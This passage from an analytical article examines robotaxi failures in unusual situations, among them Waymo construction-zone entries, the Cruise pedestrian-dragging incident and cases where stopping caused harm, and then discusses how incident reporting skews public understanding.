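Waymo then changed the software to recognise construction zones better, to give them more weight against other hazards, and to slow the vehicle when it detects that it may be in one. The last change is the most general because it doesn't require the software to identify the vehicle's surroundings with certainty. All the company's driverless vehicles had the update by June 29.

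On November 5, three Waymo vehicles entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. California's DMV barred the company from operating driverless vehicles on freeways on November 11. A spokesperson told KQED that "recurring incursions" into zones with workers present had created an imminent hazard (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

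Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on Route 101. The episodes may well be rare per mile driven, but similar entries followed the company's corrections in both April and June. Waymo has not published the cause of the November failures, which may be new. To return to California's freeways, the company must show that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, which is a broader test than fixing one known fault.

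### When stopping or pulling over does the harm

In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. According to Understanding AI, it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Stopping at the roadside is usually better than stopping in a traffic lane. Pulling over was wrong in this case because a person was under the car, and the software apparently did not register this. A pedestrian, a collision and a stop at the kerb are each foreseeable, but their combination reversed the correct response, just as a construction worker's hand on a stop sign changes what a driver should do.

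A rule that a car must stay still after hitting someone would have prevented this injury, but sometimes the car needs to move. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager opened the door of a Waymo moving at 35 mph and got out. The car braked, ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph and stopped on top of it. It stayed there for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more cautious about moving after a collision because of what happened at Cruise. If so, that caution contributed to the teenager's harm.

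A vehicle that stops at the edge of its ODD can also create a hazard. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway, where the company had not cleared it to drive, and it stopped on a stretch with no shoulder. Two vehicles collided nearby, and one of them crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. In Miami in March 2026, road works led another Waymo to the limit of its permitted area. A passenger wrote that it braked suddenly, stopped diagonally across a freeway on-ramp and stayed there for 45 minutes.

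When Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them on expressways, several crashes seem to have followed. All these cases are evidence against assuming that stopping is a safe default. Whether it is safe depends on where the car is, what is touching it, and how many other cars are stopping too.

### Reported successes

A company's description of a success deserves the same questions. In January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, and that a human driver could not have slowed as quickly. If the speeds are right, the car had only about an eighth of its original kinetic energy when it struck the child:

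(6/17)² ≈ 0.12

Quick braking probably prevented a worse injury. But the comparison starts only when the child comes into view, so it leaves out the car's speed before then. A careful driver might already have been going more slowly, because it was drop-off time and the car was 40 feet past a 15 mph zone. A child running into the road near a school is also a familiar danger, so even a perfect response would be little evidence of how the car handles unusual situations.

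Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion, told the New York Times that software developed in one city increasingly works in the next without local retraining. Waymo had recently gone fully driverless in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa within about a month. A spokesperson said the rate of edge cases was falling. Both claims are plausible, but neither came with figures.

They also fit the newspaper's finding that problems are accumulating. Waymo issued three recalls in roughly eight months from December 2025, compared with three in the previous 22 months, so the pace nearly tripled. But its fleet also grew, from about 700 cars in early 2025 to nearly 4,000 by the summer of 2026. The total number of strange encounters can rise while the number per mile falls, and a city's fire department will notice the increase in the total.

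### What the cases have in common

| Case | What was unusual | Foreseen? | Noticed? | What the vehicles did | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut, 2025 | Many cars at dark lights at once | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Crossed thousands of junctions, but some blocked streets while waiting for staff | Fix was specific to power cuts |
| July 4 gridlock, 2026 | Hours in dense crowds, with no access for tow trucks | Yes | Unclear | Blocked streets; some ran out of charge | Unknown |
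| Firework in the road, 2026 | A person lighting an explosive in front of the car | Unclear | Unclear | Drove over it | Unknown |
| Floods, 2026 | Deep water | Yes | Yes in San Antonio, probably not in Atlanta | Drove in | Repeated in Atlanta; after later updates, a car stopped but blocked a lane |
| School buses, 2025–26 | Little, apart from a conflict between two software features | Yes | Yes | Stopped, then drove on | Violations continued, at least one for a different reason |
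| Freeway construction, 2026 | New layouts of familiar signs and cones | Yes | Not always | Drove into closed lanes | Similar entries after two rounds of fixes |
| Cruise, 2023 | A person under the car | Unclear | Apparently not | Pulled over and dragged her | A Waymo later did harm by staying still |

In most of these cases, someone had foreseen the general type of situation, which weakens the common view that edge cases are events no engineer could have imagined. The failures more often came from a detail the plan left out, such as the number of cars requesting help or the chance that a staff member would give the wrong answer.

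Koopman told the New York Times that the technology "struggles to know when it's in a novel situation", so the cars often don't request help. This explanation fits Knudsen's ride in Atlanta and some of the construction zone incidents. It fits the power cut and the January school bus incident less well, because the cars requested help in both. In San Antonio, the software detected the danger but the car continued, so better detection of novel situations would have helped only if it had also changed the decision to continue.

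The repeated failures suggest that Waymo's fixes often address only part of a problem. A restriction on fast roads in bad weather did not protect a car from a sudden storm in Atlanta, and better knowledge of planned closures did not stop cars from driving between cones. But these cases can't show what share of Waymo's fixes succeed, because a fix that works leaves nothing to report.

### What case reports leave out

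Public cases overstate how often robotaxis fail, because people film a robotaxi that blocks a street and ignore one that drives past a strange obstacle. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 unusual situations and mishandles 20 of them. If bystanders post half of the failures and one in 200 of the successes, the public will see ten failures and about five successes, a failure rate of about two-thirds when the true rate is 2%.

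Companies choose which successes to publish, which skews the record in the other direction, and some disclose much more than others. Tesla redacts its public crash reports, so outsiders can't tell whether an unusual situation was involved. Zoox's reports on its five recent injury crashes describe mostly ordinary conflicts, such as two vehicles moving into the same space. Understanding AI quotes Steven Shladover, a transport researcher at Berkeley, as saying that censors in China remove posts about automated vehicles that crash or break down. The Wuhan stoppage became known abroad partly because it was too large to hide. If few incidents are listed for one of these companies, it may have had few problems or driven few miles, or little information may be public.

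The public accounts also don't describe the training data. Waymo may have trained on hundreds of floods before San Antonio or on none like the one on that road, and outsiders can't tell which from the incident.

Smith proposes that after an incident, Waymo should explain what happened and why, including what it doesn't yet know. It should also say how it will reduce the risk of similar incidents, and later report when and how it has done so. For the floods, Waymo could explain how its software estimates water depth, when its vehicles now stop, and whether the same rule applies on a slow street with a burst water main.
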